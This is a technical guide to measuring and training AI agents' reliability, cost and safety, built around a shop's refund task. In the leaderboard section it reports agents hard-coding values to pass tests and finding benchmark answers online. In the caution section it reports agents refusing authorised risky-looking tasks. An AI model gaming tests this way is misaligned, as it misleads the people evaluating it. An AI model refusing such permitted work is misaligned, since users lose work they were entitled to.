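A shop could use the first agent straight away if it can recognise the other 40% of requests and send them to staff. It couldn't safely give the second agent any request. But the second agent can already handle every request some of the time, so its developer only has to make it more consistent.

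### Intervals that resample whole tasks

Eight runs of one task tell the tester less about the agent than single runs of eight different tasks, because runs of the same task share its difficulty. An interval that treats all attempts as independent is therefore too narrow. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over tasks. Suppose the shop has 50 tasks with 8 runs each:

1. Calculate the chosen measure for every task from its 8 runs.
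2. Draw 50 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all 8 runs of every task drawn.
3. Average the measure over the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.
5. To compare two agents, use the same drawn tasks for both, record the difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

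Step 5 matters because two agents' separate intervals can overlap even when one agent is clearly better on the same tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) used this procedure for pass^k with 97 tasks and 4 runs of each. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which had 15 tasks and 5 runs of each, calculating intervals over attempts would have made them too narrow by a factor of about 1.5. Fifteen tasks is a small sample even for the bootstrap, and the study treats its intervals as approximate.

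### More tasks or more runs

Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts. With $M$ tasks and $n$ runs of each, its variance is

$$\frac{v}{M} + \frac{q}{nM},$$

where $v$ is how much the success probability $\rho$ varies from task to task, and $q$ is the average of $\rho(1-\rho)$, the noise between runs. More tasks shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second.

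Suppose the tester can afford 400 attempts, and the agent's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $v = 1/12$ and $q = 1/6$. The standard error depends heavily on how the tester divides them:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 0.068 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 0.035 |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 0.025 |

Milletarì and Kundu simulated the first design and found a standard error of 0.073 when they accounted for the task structure, and 0.025 when they wrongly treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks.

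If the tasks are an independent sample of what customers ask for, spreading a fixed number of attempts over more tasks never worsens the estimate of average success on new requests. The table doesn't apply if all 400 tasks are small variations on the shoe return.

Running each task more times is useful when the tester needs pass^k, which can't be estimated with fewer than k runs per task, or wants to find the tasks on which the agent's results vary from run to run. It also helps when the tester cares only about a fixed set of tasks, for instance when checking whether an update has broken any of the shop's 50 standard requests. The term $v/M$ then drops out, because the tester isn't generalising to other tasks.

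### Thinkingbox

The largest body of repeated runs on tasks like the shoe return comes from ThinkingBox-Bench, released in August 2026. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks, or 10,140 attempts per model. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The researchers modelled them on confidential support cases but invented all the records.

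As in the shoe example, an attempt passes only if the final database holds the required changes and no others. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the final message, for example to make sure the agent did not reveal confidential details about a hotel. In the other 477, what the agent told the customer does not affect whether the attempt passes.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks always passed | Tasks never passed |
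|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 89.35% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to a real example of the two imaginary agents with equal averages. Their pass@1 scores are about a point apart, well within the error, so a leaderboard based on single attempts would show them as equal. But GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 378 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99.

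The pass^20 column uses the shortcut $(c/n)^k$. Li and colleagues chose it because the exact formula, with 20 runs and k = 20, gives a task zero if any run fails, which leaves little to distinguish weak models. The exact figure is the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs, which is 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5's published 47.53% already equals its exact share, so its lead over the other models is somewhat larger than the column shows.

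Some of the inconsistency may not come from the agents. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, so if 1% of attempts had a system error, even a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 0.82. The simulated user also made things up. Two language models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for an unsupported or contradictory claim. The rate was 10.4% in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in those with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, but the simulated user's errors may still explain a little of GPT-5.4's lower consistency.

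### How the attempts failed

Li and colleagues assigned each failed attempt one dominant cause. The table shows the 14-model average and results for three of the models that differ most.

| Cause | Average | Claude Opus 5 | o3-pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error or failed lookup, never recovered from | 79.9% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 69.8% |
| Wrong change to the database | 10.3% | 2.0% | 27.8% | 4.7% |
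| Request left unresolved or confirmation missing | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 24.7% |
| Required change never attempted | 2.9% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

Tool errors probably cause fewer failures than the first row shows, because the labels follow a fixed order of priority. An attempt with both an unrecovered tool error and a wrong refund counts only as a tool error.

Most failures would have looked like successes to anyone who didn't check the database. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended cleanly after at least one call that could change records, and 67% also had no error in the last tool result. In 43% of the failures, the database contained a change that the task did not call for.

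### What reinforcement learning improved

The training run that raised Qwen3.8-27B from 51.70% to 60.78% used 187 tasks that are not in the benchmark, most of them neither too hard nor too easy for the untrained model. Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on ThinkingBox-Bench, found no clear difference between the trained and untrained models in pass@5 or pass@20, but pass^k rose. Training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time, an improvement that a developer tracking only pass@20 would have missed.

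The average gain also includes losses on individual tasks. The pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. The 95% interval excluded zero for 164 of the changes. By domain, the gain ranged from 3.9 points in retail to 14.5 in the bank's internal support. Milletarì and Kundu report standard errors of about 1 point for each domain gain, which matches what noise between runs alone would produce. These errors therefore describe the 507 tasks tested and understate the uncertainty about the gains on new tasks.

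### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k covers only one kind of reliability, namely whether an agent succeeds again under the same conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
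|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}} / \text{Acc}_{\text{normal}},\ 1)$ |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | $1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (f_t - y_t)^2$ |
| Safety | How bad are its violations? | $1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$ |

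Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that pass task $t$. Acc is the success rate. After finishing task $t$, the agent states its confidence $f_t$ that it succeeded, and $y_t$ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions and resource use are across runs. The robustness score averages over tool faults, altered tool formats and reworded requests.

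Overall reliability is the plain average of the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

The consistency formula gives high scores to agents that get the same result on every run, whether they pass or fail. An agent that passes the shoe return in 3 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 on that task, while an agent that fails all five scores 1. The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs, because small samples often come out uneven by chance. With five runs per task, an agent with a true 60% chance of passing each task would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents with the same number of runs per task. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*,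 the study's results page, the first version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, a worse fault that the team corrected for the final paper.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had sound answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then reworded each request in five ways, changed the tools' formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

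Over those two years, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On Princeton's tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The overall score exaggerates the contrast because its parts behave differently. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it had little room to rise. Predictability varies widely, from 0.43 to 0.84, and the newer models' stated confidence matches their success rates better. Consistency is more worrying. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.84, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Some of the inconsistency is harmless, because agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which lowers the score even when both orders are valid.

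Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. On GAIA, the models did not get better at telling their own successes from their failures, although their average confidence became more accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, that a language model judged the safety violations, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different formulas. They also turned off random sampling where the model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less reliable than the ones tested.

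### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

One objection is that better models will fix problems with consistency and confidence even if nobody measures them. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and a stated confidence of 100% would always be accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is perfect. They note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, with one failing on a known set of tasks and the other failing unpredictably.

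For a given average success rate $\bar{p}$, pass^k can't be lower than $\bar{p}^k$, so capability does guarantee some reliability. With eight attempts, the minimum pass^k is 0.017 at an average of 60%, 0.66 at 95% and 0.92 at 99%. The objection is therefore reasonable for simple requests that an agent almost never gets wrong, but weak for ThinkingBox-Bench, where the best average is 66.5%. High accuracy on one wording of a request also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another wording.

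### METR's task-length measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines its main measure, the time horizon, for a given success rate. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers run each agent six times on every task, fit a curve of success against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

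The two horizons can be far apart. According to figures from METR's August 2025 report, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, less than a fifth as long.

More recent time horizons are much longer and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solves most of the tasks and few are very long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

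Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A small change in success rate can therefore probably shift an 80% horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's, by a large amount. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes their doubling time by less than 10%.

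A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Users can't determine from the horizon alone which of these groups a new task belongs to, so the horizon can't replace pass^k.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the quality of each task. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent would score 98% and would have no 99% horizon.

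## Weighing success against cost, time and harm

The most successful agent may still be the wrong choice if it costs too much, keeps customers waiting or makes expensive mistakes. Suppose the shop has tested two agents on returns, counting a refund for the wrong pair or a payment without consent as a harmful error:

| | Success | Cost per task | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | $2.00 | 2% |
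| Agent B | 62% | $0.30 | 0.5% |

Agent A succeeds more often than agent B but costs more and is less safe. If B also succeeded more often, the shop could drop A without working out what a successful return is worth. In real comparisons, one agent is often better on every measure, so it's worth checking for this before debating priorities.

### Three ways to decide

The first method is to find the set of agents on the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A and B are both on it. A third agent with 60% success, a cost of $0.50 and 1% harmful errors would not be, because B is better on all three measures.

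Finding the frontier doesn't require a judgment about what success or harm is worth, but without that judgment it can't be used to choose between A and B. It also treats small and large advantages the same, so an agent that costs one cent less than every other stays on the frontier however often it fails.

The second method is a weighted sum, which puts everything in one unit. Let $s$ be the success rate, $v$ the value of a success, $c$ the cost per task, $h$ the rate of harmful errors and $H$ the cost of one. The value of an agent per task is

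$$vs - c - Hh.$$

| Value of a success | Cost of a harmful error | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Ignored | $1.50 | $2.80 | B |
| $50 | Ignored | $33.00 | $30.70 | A |
| $50 | $500 | $23.00 | $28.20 | B |

The shop doesn't need exact prices to choose between A and B. A is better whenever $0.08v > 1.70 + 0.015H$. If a success is worth $50, B is better once a harmful error costs more than about $153, so the shop only has to judge whether a wrong refund costs more or less than that.

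In a weighted sum, extra successes can offset harm, and the total doesn't show it. In the last row, ten extra successes cancel one harmful error. In one test of SURE-Act, the controller that Liu, Jiao and colleagues trained, the gain in task score outweighs the rise in critical errors when the two have equal weight, but not when a critical error counts double.

The third method is to set a limit that every agent must meet before anything else is compared. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, state the aim in this form. With $S$ equal to 1 when the agent completes an authorised task and $F$ equal to 1 when it attempts or takes a forbidden action, the goal is to

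$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[S] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[F] \le \epsilon.$$

If the shop limits harmful errors to 1%, it rejects A no matter how much a success is worth. If the limit is 3%, both agents qualify and the shop treats them as equal on harm, even though A makes four times as many harmful errors. The shop also needs a minimum success rate, because an agent that does nothing meets any limit on harm.

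Checking that an agent meets a limit on rare errors takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an agent's harmful-error rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 independent attempts with no harmful errors. Even agent B, whose true rate is 0.5%, would complete 300 attempts without one only about 22% of the time.

The methods work best together. The shop can first reject agents that break a limit, then drop those that another agent beats on every measure, and finally use prices to compare the rest. Rabanser and colleagues took the first step when they left safety out of their reliability average.

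### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports cost alongside accuracy for nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. One program ran all the agents and recorded every model call.

Higher spending rarely produced the best result. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, one of the leaderboard's pages, shows how lopsided the comparisons can be. The costs are totals for all 50 tasks.

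| Model | Success | Cost | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 56% | $11.36 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | $42.11 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | $180.49 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | $5.43 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high effort | 28% | $0.31 | Yes |

Opus 4.1 cost 16 times as much as o4-mini with no sign of a benefit. The table can't show that o4-mini is better, because its lead of two percentage points is a single task and nearly half the tasks have known faults. The two models also ran in different scaffolds. In an older table, Princeton University's *TAU-bench Retail*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.2% for $46 and GPT-4.5 scored 70.4% for $1,135.

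Kapoor and colleagues use a slightly stricter frontier than the one above. A developer can split tasks between two agents to get any mixture of their costs and success rates, so an agent has to beat these mixtures too. They also include the option of using no agent, which has zero success at zero cost. Under these rules, the agent with the most successes per dollar is always on the frontier. That probably helps explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash is on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, though its 28% success rate on airline tasks is probably too low for most airlines.

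The frontier also shifts when prices change. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a tester should record tokens as well as dollars. Some of the leaderboard's costs are overstated because they leave out discounts for cached text.

In the best-known result, Kapoor and colleagues compared four models at lower and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They state in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Most settings were also run only once. If effort made no difference, chance would lower the score in nearly half the comparisons, and ties would add a few more. So extra reasoning often didn't help, but there's little evidence that it did harm. For the Anthropic models, "high" effort was only 4,096 tokens.

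According to the home page of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the team has since paused adding new models so it can work on reliability, and has declared one benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved. Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8% on it, or 95.5% after people corrected the grading, at a cost of $87. Opus 4.1 in the older scaffold had scored 51.1% for $412. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs in the leaderboard's data, from 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Many pairings of model and scaffold are missing, so a model's average partly depends on which scaffolds it was tested in.

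### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the agents' logs for specific behaviours. People checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, but nobody measured how many cases the search missed.

The most important finding for weighing harm is that very different failures all scored zero on the benchmarks. On airline tasks, agents paid with the wrong credit card, refunded $200 when the rules allowed $100, and charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. An agent that declined to act would have scored no worse. These examples come from a scaffold whose prompt contained some of the test tasks. The team discovered this leak only by reading the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and threw out the scaffold's scores. The examples still show that such errors happen, but not how often.

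Some high scores were suspect too. Agents wrote plausible values into their code to pass tests, and in eight cases an agent came across the benchmark's answers online. At least two of the three published examples of agents finding answers online are fairly innocent, because the agent noticed the answer and carried on without it.

Roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle the agent didn't cause, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is some evidence that extra calls are worth making, but easier tasks may also leave more room for checking. Some extra calls aren't checks, and in CostBench the repeated and surplus calls were mostly wasted.

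### ShellBench

The findings on reasoning effort differ for newer models. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. They based the tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Most workspaces contain well over a hundred files, some outdated or contradictory. An attempt passes only if it meets every correctness and safety criterion.

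The December version of the study covers 84,600 attempts at three effort settings. Eighteen of the 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. About three quarters of that fall came from one scaffold, Pi, where 13.7% of the model's attempts failed every criterion and may have delivered nothing.

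The table averages over scaffolds and effort settings. The last column covers all attempts, right or wrong.

| Model | Passed | Cost per attempt | Failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | 9.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | $0.56 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | $0.46 | 20.6% |
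| Hy4 | 49.3% | $0.085 | 15.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are both on the frontier, but Sol is the better choice for most purposes. Per hundred tasks, Astra costs $91 more and passes about 1.1 more, or roughly $83 for each extra success. Claude Fable 5.2 is on the simple frontier but not the stricter one, because sending 70% of tasks to Astra and 30% to Sol would cost the same $0.83 per task and pass 62.2%. That is only 0.3 points more than Fable, which is too small a gap to take seriously.

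On success and cost alone, 8 of the 19 models are on the frontier. Adding safety raises that to 11, and with enough measures nearly every model would be on it. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, joins because it fails safety criteria 0.2 points less often than the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

Averaging over effort settings hides the differences between them. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 66.4% for $0.77, a higher pass rate than GPT-6 Astra reached at any setting and a lower cost than GPT-6 Astra's average. The scaffold can matter as much. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% for $0.60 in Pi and 62.4% for $1.94 in OpenClaw. The typical gap between the best and worst model was 47.9 points, compared with 8.3 between scaffolds, but among the five best models the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between scaffolds.

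Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, but this isn't a rate of harm. One safety criterion requires a plan to allow for a child's school pickup, and 646 of 846 attempts failed it, some perhaps only because they didn't mention the pickup. The judge may also be too strict, since human annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. All-or-nothing grading can similarly understate success. On the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts picked the right place, but only 220 passed, mostly because the others didn't name every file they had relied on.

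The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the best-performing models. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds tested, though it did not come first. The costs are estimates based on list prices.

### Questions and the user's time

Time is the least well measured of these quantities. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of tasks at once, which distorted their timings, and Koc and colleagues don't use their own timings to rank scaffolds. A shop that cares how long customers wait has to time the agents itself under realistic load. Most of the published evidence is about the number of questions an agent asks.

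Asking users more clarifying questions helps agents up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), success on airline and retail tasks rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit on them. The average number of steps fell slightly, from 24.2 with no questions to 23.6 at a limit of 16. Beyond that limit, steps rose again with no gain in success. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found a similar plateau on software tasks, and the more questions an agent asked, the smaller the share that users could answer.

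Agents also ask many unnecessary questions. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to the task's requirements. An agent that skipped these questions would save the user time and probably succeed at just as many tasks.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents asked for details they needed and how often they asked unnecessary questions, using 130 phone tasks. Agents could work out some missing details from the user's past activity, but only the user knew the others. The seven agents asked for at most 44.2% of the details that only the user knew, yet between 23% and 40% of their questions were unnecessary. Adding a separate clarification phase involved a trade-off, because it raised both success and the share of unnecessary questions. There was no such trade-off between Gemini 3.1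 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, because Gemini asked for slightly more of the necessary details (23.9% against 21.2%) and asked slightly fewer unnecessary questions.

### Caution and completed tasks

A cautious agent avoids harm partly by refusing work it should do. Yang, Mi and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of tasks. One task in each pair looks risky but is authorised, like a large refund that a manager has approved. The other looks routine but is unauthorised, like a refund to somebody else's card.

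| Model | Completes risky-looking authorised tasks | Handles routine-looking unauthorised tasks safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "Uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The trade-off is clearest between the two Qwen versions. There is none between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, because Kimi K3 completes twice as many authorised tasks with the same safety score. Choosing between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 is harder because the two columns cover different kinds of request. The shop would have to weight them by how often it receives each kind and what each mistake costs.

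Yang, Mi and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises the agent's reasoning just before it acts, using information about permissions from the run so far. Across ten combinations of model and scaffold, it raised completion of the risky-looking tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on the unauthorised ones by 5.4, though safety fell in two of the ten. Language models simulated the tools and judged the results, so the gains may differ with real systems.

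Caution can seem to reduce an agent's success partly because tests count a clarifying question as a failure. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave agents 60 tasks such as emailing "Alex" when there might be several people of that name. Agents that acted directly always chose the right tool, but they acted on the wrong person or item in 24% to 26% of runs. Requiring agents to identify the target first eliminated these errors but lowered the completion rate, because agents held back when the request was ambiguous. In the shoe return, holding back means asking "which pair?", and a test that ends there records a failure even though the customer could easily answer.

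## Training an agent towards the targets

If a test counts a clarifying question such as "which pair?" as a failure, its score is misleading, and an agent trained on that score will learn to stop asking. In training, the model usually imitates good attempts first, then learns from pairs of better and worse decisions, and finally attempts tasks itself and learns from rewards. Developers often skip the second stage, and some start directly with rewards.

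### Imitating good attempts

The developer collects successful trajectories and trains the model to predict the agent's part of them, token by token. The tool results stay in the context, but the training loss excludes them because the agent doesn't write them. For the shoe return, the model would learn to write the `find_orders` call and then, when the result lists two pairs, to write the question.

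Imitation is a good way to teach an agent call formats, tool choice and the usual order of steps, but a poor way to teach it to recover from errors, because flawless attempts contain none.

Imitating examples can also teach a model the wrong habit. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 400 examples lowered its accuracy on API-Bank, a test of tool calls, from 62.5% to 50.6%. Its score on BFCL's irrelevance tasks fell from 62.7% to 8.1%, apparently because it had learned to call a tool whatever the request. But 400 examples raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's API-Bank accuracy from 30.7% to 53.6%, perhaps because it had more to learn about how to write a call.

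The August 2026 chemistry study, *One Policy Is Enough*, found imitation more useful. It compared imitation, reinforcement learning, and the two in sequence on 200 questions that each need two to six tool calls. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
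| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 65.5% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

Imitation alone beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation helped the Qwen models but lowered Llama's score by 5.5 points (11 of 200 questions), though some of that drop may be chance. Llama's score fell even though its tool calls matched the answer key slightly better than before. The reward scored only the tool calls, so this stage did not penalise worse final answers.

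### Training on preferred and rejected decisions

For preference training, the developer takes one point in a conversation and supplies two continuations. After `find_orders` returns two pairs of shoes, the preferred continuation asks which pair and the rejected one refunds the running shoes. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_0(y^{+})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_0(y^{-})}\right),$$

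where $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected continuations, $\pi$ is the probability the model gives them now, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave them before this training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the ratios count.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. If the probability of asking the question falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and the probability of issuing the wrong refund falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the loss improves even though the agent asks less often. The developer should therefore also check that the preferred decision has become more likely.

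Preference training suits choices between calling, asking and abstaining, where the alternatives are few and somebody can say which is better. In the When2Call experiment, it taught a model to hold back without reducing its correct calls, whereas imitation had reduced them. The shop would need some pairs that prefer asking and others that prefer calling, including orders with one item where the question is the rejected continuation. The method is less suited to decisions whose value becomes clear only many steps later, because the developer has to know which continuation is better before training.

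### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In reinforcement learning the agent attempts the task, and the developer needs only a way to score the result. Most of the recent work on agents uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation ("policy" here means the model being trained). One round goes like this:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting state.
2. The reward function gives each attempt a score $r_i$.
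3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score, $\mu$.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that text from attempts with positive advantages becomes likelier and text from the others becomes less likely.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, write the advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-\mu)^2},$$

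where $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Step 5 also has a brake. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often about 20%, in the direction of its advantage, the update stops pushing it further.

Suppose one of four attempts at the shoe return succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With two successes the advantages would be 1 and −1, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

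If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all four succeed. For an agent with success probability $p$ and a group of $n$ attempts, the chance of such a wasted group is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is 66% with four attempts and 19% with sixteen.

A small bonus for correct format changes what the model learns from a group of failed attempts. Suppose all four attempts fail, but two are well formatted and earn 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, exactly as if those two had succeeded, and the model learns only format from that task. The bonus matters much less in a group where one well-formatted attempt completes the refund, two others are well formatted but fail, and the fourth earns nothing. The rewards are then 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and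 the advantages are 1.72, −0.50, −0.50 and −0.72.

Developers therefore look for tasks that the agent sometimes passes. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the Agents-A1 Team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2026) trained a search agent on about 2,000 questions that it had answered correctly in some, but not all, of five tries. Liu, Yin and colleagues update their estimate of each task's difficulty as the model improves, and choose tasks near its current level plus some harder ones. Their method reached 72.2% accuracy on API-Bank, compared with 66.7% when the model was trained on every task.

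Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, which also helps explain why it often makes an agent more reliable without enabling it to do much that is new, as on ThinkingBox-Bench. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each maths problem during training and found that the main change was a rise in the number of problems with nearly all 16 correct. However, one variant also reduced the number with none correct.

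### Rewards for outcomes and format

The simplest reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, so it depends entirely on the check that decides whether the task was completed. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 generated environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools. They trained Qwen3 models using three kinds of check: a language model reading the trajectory, a program comparing database states, and a language model given both the trajectory and the program's findings.

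Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model passed 36.7% of attempts on τ²-bench. Training with rewards from the language model alone lowered this to 31.0%, and training with rewards from the program alone lowered it to 29.5%. Combining the two raised it to 39.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the combined check gave partial credit and the program alone did not. Still, the results suggest that training with an unreliable reward can make an agent perform worse than it did before training.

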